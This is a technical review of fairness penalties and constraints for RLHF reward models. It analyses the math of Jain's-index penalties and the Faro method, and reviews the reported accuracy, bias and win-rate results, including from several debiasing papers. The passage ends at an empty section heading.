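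Whether the penalty raises or lowers the margin of a wrongly ranked pair depends on the rest of the batch. If the margins in the batch add up to a positive number, the penalty at τ = −1 raises a negative margin, which helps accuracy. If they add up to a negative number, it can lower a negative margin further, as it does to the −1 in a batch with margins of −3 and −1. A negative total is quite likely at the start of training, but very unlikely once the model does clearly better than chance and the batch is large.

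Other values of τ can leave the formula undefined when a margin is negative. At τ = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of each share, and a negative share has no real square root. At τ = 2, it takes the square root of the sum of the shares' reciprocals, which can also be negative. For example, margins of 3 and −1 give shares of 1.5 and −0.5, whose reciprocals add up to −1.33. Of the five tested values, only τ = −5 and τ = −1 avoid the problem, because they raise the shares to even powers. Code for the other three must clip negative margins or handle them in some other special way. The paper describes no such step, although the choice could affect the results.

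The penalty can outweigh the human labels early in training, when margins are small. F ignores scale, so dividing all margins by 100 makes F 100 times as sensitive to a change of a given size. At margins of 0.03 and 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the penalty pushes the higher margin down about six times as hard as the Bradley-Terry loss pushes it up. DPO normally starts with the policy equal to its frozen copy, so every implicit margin is exactly zero and the shares are zero divided by zero. Implementations need a safeguard there, such as a small constant in the denominator.

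### The weight depends on the batch size

Jain's index lies between 1/n and 1 for non-negative margins. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) proves that, as n grows, the index converges to the squared mean of the margin distribution divided by its mean square. F at τ = −1 is n times the index, so it grows with the number of pairs, whereas the Bradley-Terry term doesn't because it is an average.

The same λ therefore means a stronger penalty in a larger batch. At λ = 0.1, the weight on Jain's index is 0.2 with two pairs and 25.6 with 256. If half the margins are 3 and the other half are 1, the λ at which training starts to push the higher margins down falls from 0.15 with two pairs to about 0.001 with 256, far below the 0.1 that Ouyang and colleagues typically use.

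They report a global batch of 256 pairs on a machine with eight GPUs, but not how many pairs enter F at once. If the code computes F separately on each GPU for 32 pairs, the weight on Jain's index is 3.2. If it also splits those pairs into smaller groups to save memory, the weight is lower still. The same λ could therefore give a different trade-off between fairness and fit with another batch size or number of GPUs. Dividing F by n would remove most of this dependence. Very small batches would still give noisy estimates, since two pairs may happen to have similar margins even when margins vary widely across the dataset.

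### Differences that margins cannot show

The penalty depends only on margins, so it doesn't measure the gap in average scores between helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. The ordinary reward model's average margins on the two kinds of data are 0.87 and 1.08. Treating each kind as one party gives a Jain's index of 0.99, which means they were almost perfectly equal by the method's own measure without a penalty.

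Most of the unevenness the penalty can act on lies within each kind of data. If the margins roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and the model ranks 74% of pairs correctly, their standard deviation would be about 1.6. The difference between the two averages would account for about half a percent of the variance. Jain's index for the individual pairs would be about 0.29, and the penalty would mainly raise margins below 3.4 and lower those above it, whatever kind of prompt they came from.

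Ouyang and colleagues describe the parties more broadly, as "entities" that can be a kind of data, a range of answer lengths or a gender. The formula contains no labels for these entities, so they call the method "bias-agnostic" and can apply it without first deciding which bias to correct. But the method can't distinguish a margin that is small because of an answer's dialect from one that is small because the two answers are equally good.

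A penalty on the reward scores themselves can target a gap between particular categories. *Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models* proposes to minimize the mutual information between reward scores and sensitive categories, which measures how much a score reveals about the category. This would penalize a difference in average scores between two categories even if all their margins were identical. However, it requires category labels, and it would also penalize a difference that reflects real quality.

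### The multiplicative version

Ouyang and colleagues propose a second objective that multiplies the two parts instead of adding them. In both the preprint and the conference version, it reads

loss = −[average of log σ(m_i)] × F_τ^γ

where γ controls the strength of the fairness factor and is typically 0.5. As printed, this formula seems to reward unevenness whenever F is positive. The Bradley-Terry loss is a positive number, and training tries to make the product small. A more even allocation has a larger F, which makes the product larger.

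Margins of 3 and 1 have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.181, and margins of 1.7 and 1.7 have a lower loss of 0.168. At τ = −1 and γ = 0.5, the fairness factor multiplies the uneven pair's loss by √1.6 and the even pair's by √2. The results are 0.229 and 0.237, so the uneven pair now has the lower loss. Margins of 2 and 2 would still have a lower loss than margins of 3 and 1, but only because their Bradley-Terry loss is low enough to offset the larger factor.

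The mistake seems to come from the general objective, which maximizes utility times fairness. That works when utility is positive, but here utility is an average log-likelihood, which is always negative, so multiplying it by a larger fairness factor makes it more negative. Dividing the loss by F^γ would fix the problem for τ below 1. For τ above 1, F is negative and has no real square root, but multiplying the loss by a power of |F| would work, because |F| shrinks as the margins become more even.

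The experiments may not have used the formula as written. Ouyang and colleagues report that the multiplicative version made reward distributions more consistent across kinds of data. That result would be surprising if the formula rewarded uneven margins, but it would still be possible, because the distributions also depend on the level of the scores. Their released code may divide by the measure or handle the sign differently. Until someone compares the code with the formula, the additive version is the safer basis for conclusions about how much evening out margins reduces preference accuracy.

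## Experiments that even out rewards across kinds of data

When Ouyang and colleagues penalized uneven margins, average accuracy barely changed. On held-out pairs from the dataset they trained on, it was 73.81% without the penalty and 73.55% with the additive version. They report a single run of each model, so a difference this small could be chance. Other researchers tested penalties and corrections for specific features, such as length, and found larger gains and losses, which often cancel out in the average.

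### Accuracy with and without the penalty

Ouyang and colleagues trained three reward models for one epoch on HH-RLHF: a plain Bradley-Terry model and one for each version of their penalty. They used two base models, LLaMA3-SFT and Qwen2.5-SFT, both already trained on example answers to follow instructions, but don't say which one produced the accuracy results. They tested the reward models on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and on RewardBench, a benchmark whose prompts differ in kind from those in the training data.

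The paper does not report the test set sizes, but all of its percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers if the sets have the sizes in this table.

| Test data | Pairs | Plain model | Additive penalty | Multiplicative penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 2,354 | 74.38% | 73.49% | 74.30% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 2,312 | 73.23% | 73.62% | 73.62% |
| HH-RLHF, average | | 73.81% | 73.55% | 73.96% |
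| RewardBench, Chat | 358 | 93.02% | 94.41% | 94.41% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 456 | 57.02% | 57.02% | 53.29% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 1,431 | 84.98% | 83.86% | 85.53% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 740 | 77.43% | 78.24% | 76.76% |
| RewardBench, average | | 78.11% | 78.38% | 77.50% |

The additive penalty reduced average accuracy on HH-RLHF by 0.35% in relative terms. Accuracy fell by 1.2% on the helpful pairs and rose slightly on the harmless pairs. The multiplicative version raised accuracy by 0.2% on HH-RLHF and lowered it by 0.8% on RewardBench.

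The largest change was on Chat Hard, which contains trickier comparisons. The multiplicative version lost 3.7 points there, or 6.5% of the plain model's accuracy. The plain model was only 7.0 points above chance, so the penalty removed more than half of that margin. This result is hard to interpret because the printed formula for the multiplicative version seems to reward uneven margins.

The additive model's apparent gain on RewardBench depends on how the average is calculated. Ouyang and colleagues give the four categories equal weight, so one Chat pair counts as much as four Reasoning pairs. The plain model ranks 2,382 of the 2,985 pairs correctly and the additive model 2,377, so weighting every pair equally turns the gain of 0.27 points into a loss of 0.17.

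### How much could be chance

Two models evaluated on the same test pairs can differ in accuracy only because of pairs that one ranks correctly and the other doesn't. If there are D such pairs and neither model is really better, the difference in how many pairs they rank correctly has a standard error of about √D. Ouyang and colleagues don't report D, but 10% of the test pairs is a reasonable guess for illustration.

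On the helpful data, D would then be 235 and the standard error about 15 pairs. The additive model ranked 21 fewer pairs correctly than the plain model, a difference of 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. For all of HH-RLHF, the 95% confidence interval would run from a gain of 0.7 points to a loss of 1.2 points. The experiment is therefore some evidence against a large loss of accuracy, but it can't distinguish a loss of one point from no loss.

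The drop on Chat Hard is less likely to be due to chance. It is 17 pairs, or 2.5 standard errors if the models disagree on 10% of the pairs and 1.8 if they disagree on 20%. But the table contains twelve comparisons with the plain model. If these were independent and the penalties had no effect, the probability of at least one difference of 2.5 standard errors or more would be about 13%.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test pairs. Retraining the same model with the data in a different random order would also change its accuracy, and only repeated runs could show by how much. Ouyang and colleagues report "no significant performance difference" between the models, but no significance test. They also don't report preference fit, which a penalty on margins could change without affecting accuracy.

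### Why the score levels became more even

The plain model's score levels differed by 2.87 points between helpful and harmless data, but its average margins differed by only 0.21. Ouyang and colleagues' plots show that both penalties brought the two score distributions closer together, on HH-RLHF and on RewardBench. This is surprising because the penalties depend only on margins, not on levels.

The narrower gap between the two kinds of prompt may be due to chance. In the plots, HH-RLHF scores run from about −12 to 2 for the plain model and from about −2 to 10 for the additive one. Neither objective rewards a higher overall level, so this shift probably came from the random starting point or from drift during training. If the overall level can drift by several points, the gap might also change from one run to the next. The multiplicative result fits this explanation too, because if the code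 followed the printed formula, the gap narrowed both with a term that rewards unevenness and with one that penalizes it.

The penalty could also have narrowed the gap indirectly, by reducing large margins. Suppose a model deducts two points for each violent detail, and answers to harmlessness prompts contain two such details on average while other answers contain none. The gap in levels is then four points. The model also gives very large margins to pairs in which one answer is much more violent than the other. If the penalty reduces those margins by halving the deduction, the gap in levels falls to two points.

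Training each model several times would help separate these explanations. It would also help to report the gap relative to the spread of each model's scores. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which evaluates 27 reward models, notes that average margins cannot be compared across models because each model has its own scale. A useful baseline would be the plain model with each category's average score subtracted, which closes the gap without changing accuracy.

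Ouyang and colleagues found similar changes for length and social stereotypes. Either penalty narrowed the gap in scores between answers under 50 tokens (word pieces) and answers with 300 or more. On CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotypical, the plain model tended to score that sentence higher, and the penalties reduced the difference. These results also come from plots of single runs, and CrowS-Pairs doesn't measure whether a model predicts people's preferences between chatbot answers.

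Ouyang and colleagues also tested the reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which LLaMA3-SFT wrote up to 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the best. According to an automated judge, the models trained with a penalty picked better answers. More even reward levels can't explain this, because raising or lowering the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change which one is picked. If the improvement is real, the penalties must have changed how the models rank answers to those prompts.

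### Effects on the trained language models

Ouyang and colleagues also added the penalties to DPO and evaluated the trained models on two benchmarks. In AlpacaEval 2, a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for this judge's bias toward longer answers. In MT-Bench, a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Base model | Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | MT-Bench |
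|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-SFT | DPO | 16.71% | 14.23% | 6.46 |
| LLaMA3-SFT | DPO, additive penalty | 20.48% | 15.74% | 6.70 |
| LLaMA3-SFT | DPO, multiplicative penalty | 21.10% | 16.96% | 6.58 |
| LLaMA3-SFT | DPO, length penalty | 20.87% | 11.16% | 6.48 |
| Qwen2.5-SFT | DPO | 18.93% | 13.18% | 6.59 |
| Qwen2.5-SFT | DPO, additive penalty | 21.05% | 15.25% | 7.24 |
| Qwen2.5-SFT | DPO, multiplicative penalty | 19.72% | 14.53% | 7.00 |
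| Qwen2.5-SFT | DPO, length penalty | 19.95% | 10.15% | 7.05 |

Both penalties improved every score for both base models. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Some of the gains are no larger than this, but it is encouraging that every score improved. An existing method that penalizes only length achieved similar length-controlled win rates but lower raw win rates. The fairness penalties also led to shorter answers than plain DPO, so a reduced preference for length may explain part of their benefit.

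These results don't show how accurately the trained models predict human preferences, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the implicit rewards. A penalty could reduce that accuracy and still improve the models' answers.

They varied the penalty strength λ from 0 to 0.15 at τ = −1. Scores on both benchmarks rose and then fell, and they attribute the fall to too much emphasis on fairness at the expense of utility. They therefore typically use λ = 0.1. They chose this value using the same benchmarks on which they report their gains, so those gains may be somewhat too high.

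They also tested five values of τ on LLaMA3-SFT. All five improved on plain DPO, with length-controlled win rates between 19.72% and 20.48%, but the differences are too small to show which fairness measure is best. These results are also hard to reconcile with the λ sweep, which suggests that the strength of the penalty matters more than it appears to here. In the earlier example with two margins, the penalty's effect on the loss was more than ten times as large at τ = 10 as at τ = 0.5, but the win rates at those two values were almost identical, at 19.98% and 20.01%.

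The paper doesn't include a similar sweep for reward models, so we don't know whether λ = 0.1 is close to the point where accuracy starts to fall or far below it.

### Penalties on what scores reveal about a category

*Fairness Constraints as Reliability Guarantees for RLHF Reward Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes penalizing mutual information between scores and categories. Its companion, *GUARD*, describes the training as a game in which the reward model's objective is to make its scores uninformative about the category. The two abstracts report almost no stereotype bias on the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet tests, smaller disparities on HH-RLHF after reinforcement learning, and improved fairness across 19 categories of harm in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Neither abstract gives figures for preference accuracy. The method also adds a curiosity bonus to reinforcement learning, so the penalty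 may not account for all of the improvement in the trained policies.

Such a penalty doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the categories describe prompts, but it can if they describe answers. If a model's scores are unrelated to whether an answer contains violent threats, the model can't consistently rank such answers below safe ones.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does report accuracy for a penalty of this kind. The method trains a small classifier to predict whether the preferred answer is longer, using the reward model's internal representations of both answers. The reward model learns to predict human choices while making the classifier's prediction harder. Because the penalty applies to the difference between two answers, it can change how they rank.

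One experiment used RM-Bench to test a model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained on human preference data with added flattering phrases. The length penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, from 39.9% to 44.3%. On the easy pairs, accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.7%. Overall accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.4%.

Li and colleagues also varied the penalty weight from 0.1 to 10, using a different training set. Accuracy on RewardBench was highest at a weight of 1 and dropped significantly at 10. On RM-Bench, increasing the weight from 1 to 10 raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.9% to 74.9%. The average of the easy, normal and hard scores was about 70% at both weights, so a developer who looked only at that average would miss the drop on RewardBench.

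Penalties can also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the bias they target. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to some training answers. In some versions of the data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so it didn't help predict which answer people preferred. The penalty still raised accuracy on unmodified test pairs by 2.5 and 2.8 points in two of three settings and barely changed it in the third. The penalty may have reduced overfitting in general, or the differences may reflect variation between runs.

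Their experiment on formatting also suggests that single runs can be unreliable. The plain model scored bold text higher in 89% of comparisons between otherwise identical answers, and the penalty reduced this to 51%. Average accuracy across four parts of RewardBench rose from 84.5% to 88.7%, although accuracy fell from 98.3% to 93.0% on the part where the plain model had done best. Removing the artificially biased pairs instead, about 2% of the training data, lowered the average to 78.4%. Removing so few misleading examples seems unlikely to lower accuracy by six points unless accuracy varies a good deal from run to run.

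### Correcting scores after training

Researchers can measure a correction's effect more cleanly by applying it to a finished reward model, which avoids differences between training runs. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared three such corrections on two models. The simplest deducts 0.001 points per character. The second subtracts the estimated effect of length, as in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*. The third, the paper's own method, finds neurons whose activity tracks length or other style features and sets their activity to its median value, changing fewer than 2% of neurons.

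| Reward model | Correction | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | RM-Bench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | none | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | fixed deduction | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | estimated length effect | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | neurons | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX (7 billion parameters) | none | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
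| FsfairX | fixed deduction | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | estimated length effect | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the estimated length effect left FsfairX's overall accuracy unchanged but reversed its bias. The model went from being far more accurate when the correct answer had the more elaborate style to being far more accurate when the correct answer was plainer. The overall score doesn't show this reversal because RM-Bench gives easy and hard pairs equal weight.

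On the earlier example's mix of 60% easy and 40% hard pairs, this correction would lower FsfairX's accuracy from 73.0% to 67.8%, a relative loss of 7%. The fixed deduction would raise it slightly, to 73.3%. So a moderate correction can improve accuracy even when the bias usually favors the right answer, but a stronger one can lower it.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their neuron method avoids this trade-off, but it corrected much less of the bias. The gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 41.0 to 38.6 points for GRM and grew from 38.6 to 39.9 points for FsfairX.

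A penalty should reduce accuracy less when it evens out differences that people don't care about. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on reworded and otherwise altered inputs, and trains one model with a penalty on score differences between paraphrases. This model's accuracy fell least when the inputs changed. It also ranked answers most accurately in all of the benchmark's four categories except safety. Two paraphrases of an answer should be about equally good, so giving them similar scores rarely conflicts with human judgements.

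Shinoda and colleagues also used each corrected reward model to choose preferred and rejected answers for training language models with DPO. With GRM and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the fixed deduction shortened the average answer from 2,193 to 1,571 characters. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, but the raw win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Whether this correction improved the language model depends on whether the judge's preference for longer answers is a bias or a sign that they are more useful.

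## Experiments that constrain reward models across demographic groups

Choi and colleagues designed Faro to stop a reward model from predicting one demographic group's choices much better than another's. In their tests with language models, accuracy on a question-answering benchmark never fell by more than two points and sometimes rose. However, they compared the constrained reward models with the original language models, not with unconstrained reward models, so these tests don't measure how much the fairness constraint itself reduced accuracy.

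### How large the gaps are to begin with

A developer can lose less accuracy by closing a gap between groups when the gap is smaller. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) measured such a gap by using rules to translate the prompts and answers in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons into African American Language, keeping the original preference labels. All 17 reward models tested ranked the translated pairs less accurately than the originals. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points, averaged 4, and was statistically significant for 12 models.

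If both dialects were equally common, closing a four-point gap would lower average accuracy by two points if the model got worse on mainstream English, but raise it by two points if the model got better on African American Language. The two versions of each pair have the same content, so the human preferences don't conflict.

Part of the gap may come from the translation. Students who speak the dialect rated the naturalness of the phonetic spelling rules at only 3.01 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues compared scores for the same text in both dialects, all 17 models favored mainstream English on machine-translated texts, but only six did on human-translated texts. The remaining eleven leaned toward the other dialect.

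*Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) measures agreement with public opinion rather than accuracy, comparing the scores of seven reward models with Americans' answers to opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. This suggests that the differences between groups come from something the models share, such as similar training data. Prompting the models to take a particular group's perspective did not remove their biases.

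*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* compared the average scores that reward models gave to abstracts from eight academic disciplines, which stood in for demographic groups. It concluded that better reward models are fairer, but its measure divides the largest gap between groups by the model's average score, which depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. On a test statistic that doesn't depend on the zero point, the top model on RewardBench had the second-largest group differences of the eight models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that benchmark rank doesn't predict gender or occupational bias, and that opposite biases can cancel out in an overall score.

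*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports that a recent reward model scored identical answers higher when the prompt mentioned white or male people. A developer could subtract this gap without changing any rankings, because it depends only on the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that image reward models' scores vary with the race and gender of the people pictured, so the same correction wouldn't work for them.

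### How Faro trains a reward model

Faro needs a demographic label for each preference pair, such as the gender or race of the person who asked the question or of someone in the prompt. For each group i, let q_i be the average probability that the model gives to the human choice. In its simplest version, Faro minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss under the condition that no q_i may differ from that of a reference group, q_1, by more than a set tolerance:

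loss = average of −log σ(m) + Σ w_i × (|q_1 − q_i| − tolerance)

The algorithm, rather than the developer, sets the penalty weights w_i. They start at zero, and after each round of training the algorithm raises the weight on every gap that exceeds the tolerance and lowers the others, though never below zero. If the tolerance is two percentage points and the gap is five, the weight rises after each round until the gap has shrunk to two points or the weight reaches a preset maximum.

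Comparing every group with one reference group keeps the number of constraints manageable. With 60 groups, this takes 59 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 1,770. However, two groups that each differ from the reference by two points can differ from each other by four.

Suppose that two groups are the same size, the model predicts group A's choices better, and the penalty weight is w. When the model assigns probability p to the human's choice, the penalty multiplies the usual training signal by 1 − 2wp for group A and by 1 + 2wp for group B. If w is 0.6 and p is 70%, these factors are 0.16 and 1.84, so the model learns more from group B's pairs. Once p exceeds 83%, the signal for group A changes sign, and training reduces the model's confidence in the human's choice. Faro thus narrows the gap both by improving predictions for group B and by worsening them for group A, and the balance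 depends on whether the network can still improve on group B.

Faro depends less on batch size than Ouyang and colleagues' penalty does. Choi and colleagues split each absolute difference into an upper and a lower limit, so Faro's penalty is a weighted sum of group averages. Even a small random batch then gives an unbiased estimate of the penalty's gradient, provided the code corrects for group size. Jain's index doesn't have this property.

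### What the three fairness constraints require

Faro's version of demographic parity requires the model to give the human-preferred answer the same average probability in every group. This average is the model's expected accuracy if it picked answers at random according to its own probabilities. The requirement takes this form because the first answer in each pair is always the one the human preferred, so a "positive" prediction is always correct. In lending, by contrast, demographic parity means approving the same share of applicants from each group, whether or not the decisions are right.

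Levelling down can satisfy this constraint. A reward model that gives every answer the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly fair by this measure. The Bradley-Terry loss penalizes this extreme. But as in the earlier example of two groups that differ in consistency, a model that can tell the groups apart can also close the gap by shrinking the better-served group's margins without changing any rankings. This works whenever the worst-served group's average is at least 50%. A test of Faro that reports only accuracy could therefore miss the harm entirely.

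Equal average probabilities don't guarantee equal accuracy either. Suppose the model gives the human choice a probability of 51% on every pair from one group and 49% on every pair from another. The average probabilities differ by only two points, but the model ranks all of the first group's pairs correctly and none of the second's. This example contradicts Choi and colleagues' statement that the gap in average probability is an upper bound on the gap measured by rankings.

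Equalized odds normally requires equal error rates among people with the same true outcome. The 2026 paper instead conditions on whether the model ranks the pair correctly. For example, a model whose margins are all 1 or −1 could be 90% accurate for one group and 60% for the other. In both groups, it would give the human choice a probability of 73% on correctly ranked pairs and 27% on wrongly ranked ones. Equalized odds would hold exactly, despite the 30-point accuracy gap. Choi and colleagues conditioned on the human label in an October 2025 draft. Since that label is the same for every pair, equalized odds would be identical to demographic parity.

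The paper defines counterfactual fairness as equal averages across groups within each level of an attribute that the model may use, such as age. In the case of age, this is demographic parity within age bands. The term usually refers to how a prediction would change if the same person belonged to a different group, which group averages don't measure.

### What the theorems guarantee

Choi and colleagues state four main theoretical results. None of them bounds how much the constraint can reduce accuracy, and three of the proofs have gaps.

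The first result is a fairness certificate, which guarantees with high probability that the trained model's gap exceeds the tolerance by no more than the sum of three terms. The first term comes from imperfect training in each round, the second shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and the third shrinks as the smallest group grows. The third is proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), where n is the size of the smallest group and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The certificate is therefore weakest for small minorities. For a group with 215 pairs and δ = 5%, the third term is about 12 percentage points, up to a constant factor.

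The proof assumes that the gaps are convex functions of the model's parameters, because the algorithm averages the parameters from all rounds. The assumption is false for neural networks, and even for very simple models. For example, a model with one parameter v might give every pair in group A a margin of v, while in group B it gives half the pairs a margin of 4v and the other half zero. The average probability is 50% for both groups at v = 0 and 74% for both at v = 1.06, so both models are fair. Averaging their parameters gives v = 0.53, which is unfair because the average probability is 63% for group A and 70% for group B.

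The proof also compares the learned penalty weights only with weights of zero, so it doesn't limit how badly a constraint can be violated. The October 2025 draft allows a developer to keep the single model that does best on validation data instead of the average. This is probably better, because the developer can measure that model's gaps directly.

The second result limits how much unfairness reinforcement learning can add. If the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one is K, the gap between groups can grow by at most √(2K). At K = 0.02 the limit is 20 percentage points, and at K = 0.5 it is 100 points, which is no constraint. Choosing the best of ten answers, as Choi and colleagues do in one experiment, can raise K to about 1.4. The proof uses the divergence averaged over all prompts. The policy could change far more on prompts from a small group than it does on average,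 so the true limit for that group is looser.

According to the third result, a fair reward model leads to a policy at least as fair as an unconstrained reward model would, apart from a small error. The proof relies on the claim that a smaller gap in the rewards always produces a smaller gap in the policy. The following example, with β = 1, shows why this can fail. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, people always prefer the good one, and the table gives the probability of the good answer.

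| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Unconstrained reward model | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Policy trained with it | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Fair reward model | 67% | 67% | 0 points |
| Policy trained with it | 67% | 89% | 22 points |

The unconstrained reward model happens to favor the group that the original policy served badly, so the two biases cancel. The fair reward model leaves most of the original bias in place. The earlier draft stated the theorem under "standard monotonicity assumptions", which would exclude this case. Fair rewards plausibly still help in most cases, particularly when the original policy and the reward model are biased in the same direction.

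The last result is that a Pareto frontier between error and unfairness exists. This follows because the set of achievable outcomes is closed and bounded, and it would be true of almost any training method. The result does not establish the frontier's slope, which determines how much accuracy is lost as fairness improves. Closing the gap by one point could reduce accuracy by 0.01 points or by ten. The frontier could even consist of a single outcome, with no trade-off.

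Faro does compute a number related to the slope, the final penalty weight on each constraint. In a convex problem, this weight equals the rate at which the loss rises as the tolerance tightens. With a weight of 0.6, reducing the tolerance by one percentage point would raise the average loss by about 0.006 nats. For a neural network this is only a local estimate, but publishing the weights would give some idea of how much the constraints worsen preference fit.

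### Results on employment data

The only test that compares Faro with an otherwise similar unconstrained model uses ACSEmployment, a dataset for predicting from US census data whether someone has a job. The comparison also includes Fair-Bayes, which adjusts the decision thresholds of a trained model. Calibration error measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
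|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.877 ± 0.019 | 0.115 | 0.037 ± 0.026 | 0.112 ± 0.132 |
| Fair-Bayes | 0.879 ± 0.014 | 0.109 | 0.026 ± 0.021 | 0.109 ± 0.105 |
| Faro, demographic parity | 0.889 ± 0.013 | 0.105 | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 0.111 ± 0.071 |
| Faro, equalized odds | 0.884 ± 0.019 | 0.114 | 0.012 ± 0.010 | 0.073 ± 0.037 |
| Faro, counterfactual fairness | 0.884 ± 0.016 | 0.105 | 0.018 ± 0.010 | 0.105 ± 0.066 |

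All three versions of Faro were slightly more accurate than the unconstrained model, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. These differences are smaller than the spreads, so they may be due to chance. A constraint can improve accuracy on new data by reducing overfitting, although it can't improve the best achievable loss on the training data. Calibration didn't get worse either, which is some evidence that Faro didn't level down by making the model less confident.

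The test was fairly easy, however, because the unconstrained model started with a demographic parity gap of only 3.7 points. For a plain logistic regression on the same task, *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports gaps of 8.8 points between the sexes and 16.7 points between races. The two papers may use different data or groups, but closing a larger gap would probably reduce accuracy more.

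Accuracy also had little room to fall. The unconstrained model had an accuracy of 87.7% but an F1 score of only 0.518. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Together, these figures imply that one outcome was rare and that always predicting the other would be right at least 81% of the time.

More importantly, this is an ordinary classification task with real positive and negative cases. Demographic parity here means, as usual, that the model predicts employment equally often for each group. Faro equalizes something else on preference pairs, so the result doesn't carry over to them directly.

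### Results with language models

For the language-model tests, Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of human preferences that records each participant's demographics. They tested the models on BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes, and took the option with the highest reward as the model's answer. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the context doesn't contain the answer, so the correct option is the one that says the answer can't be determined. The disambiguated questions add the missing information. A bias score of zero means that the model's errors don't lean towards or against the stereotype.

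| Base model | Constraint | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias score, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | original model | 63.91% | 83.20% | 14.73 |
| Gemma-2-2b | demographic parity | 63.20% | 83.93% | 6.81 |
| Gemma-2-2b | equalized odds | 63.72% | 82.71% | 12.96 |
| Gemma-2-2b | counterfactual fairness | 62.86% | 83.10% | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | original model | 42.14% | 71.92% | 11.91 |
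| Phi-3-Mini | demographic parity | 46.55% | 71.99% | 9.15 |
| Phi-3-Mini | equalized odds | 44.01% | 70.05% | 10.86 |
| Phi-3-Mini | counterfactual fairness | 45.92% | 71.73% | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | original model | 58.97% | 74.14% | 11.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | demographic parity | 59.18% | 75.11% | 9.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | equalized odds | 57.66% | 74.06% | 10.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | counterfactual fairness | 58.91% | 73.12% | 8.04 |

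Bias on ambiguous questions fell in all nine cases. It fell most for Gemma with demographic parity, where the bias score dropped by more than half and accuracy by only 0.7 points. Under BBQ's definition of the score, when the original model wrongly named someone, it chose the stereotyped person about 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the constrained model. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 18 comparisons, by up to 1.9 points, and rose in the other seven, by up to 4.4 points.

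These changes are hard to attribute to the fairness constraint because each Faro model differs from its baseline in three ways: it has learned from PRISM, it picks options by reward, and it has the constraint. Only the third difference is relevant to how fairness regularization affects accuracy. If an unconstrained reward model trained on PRISM would have scored 66% on Gemma's ambiguous questions, the constraint lowered the score by 2.8 points, but if it would have scored 62%, the constraint raised the score by 1.2 points.

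Some of the baseline figures also look doubtful. Choi and colleagues took Gemma's from published results. *Gemma 2* (2024), the model's technical report, gives 83.20% for ambiguous questions and 69.31% for disambiguated ones, but the Faro table lists 83.20% under disambiguated. The columns may be swapped, although that wouldn't explain the 63.91%. The Qwen baseline of 58.97% matches the figure in *Gemma 2* for an older Gemma model on the same kind of question. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

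In another test, each language model wrote ten answers to each prompt that mentioned a demographic identity, and the reward model picked one. An automated classifier then compared the toxicity of the picks with that of ordinary answers. For Gemma, the ratio was 0.19 with equalized odds, 0.46 with demographic parity and 0.71 in the baseline. But equalized odds had reduced Gemma's BBQ bias the least, so the lower toxicity may come from training on PRISM in general rather than from equal treatment of groups.

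### The frontier figure

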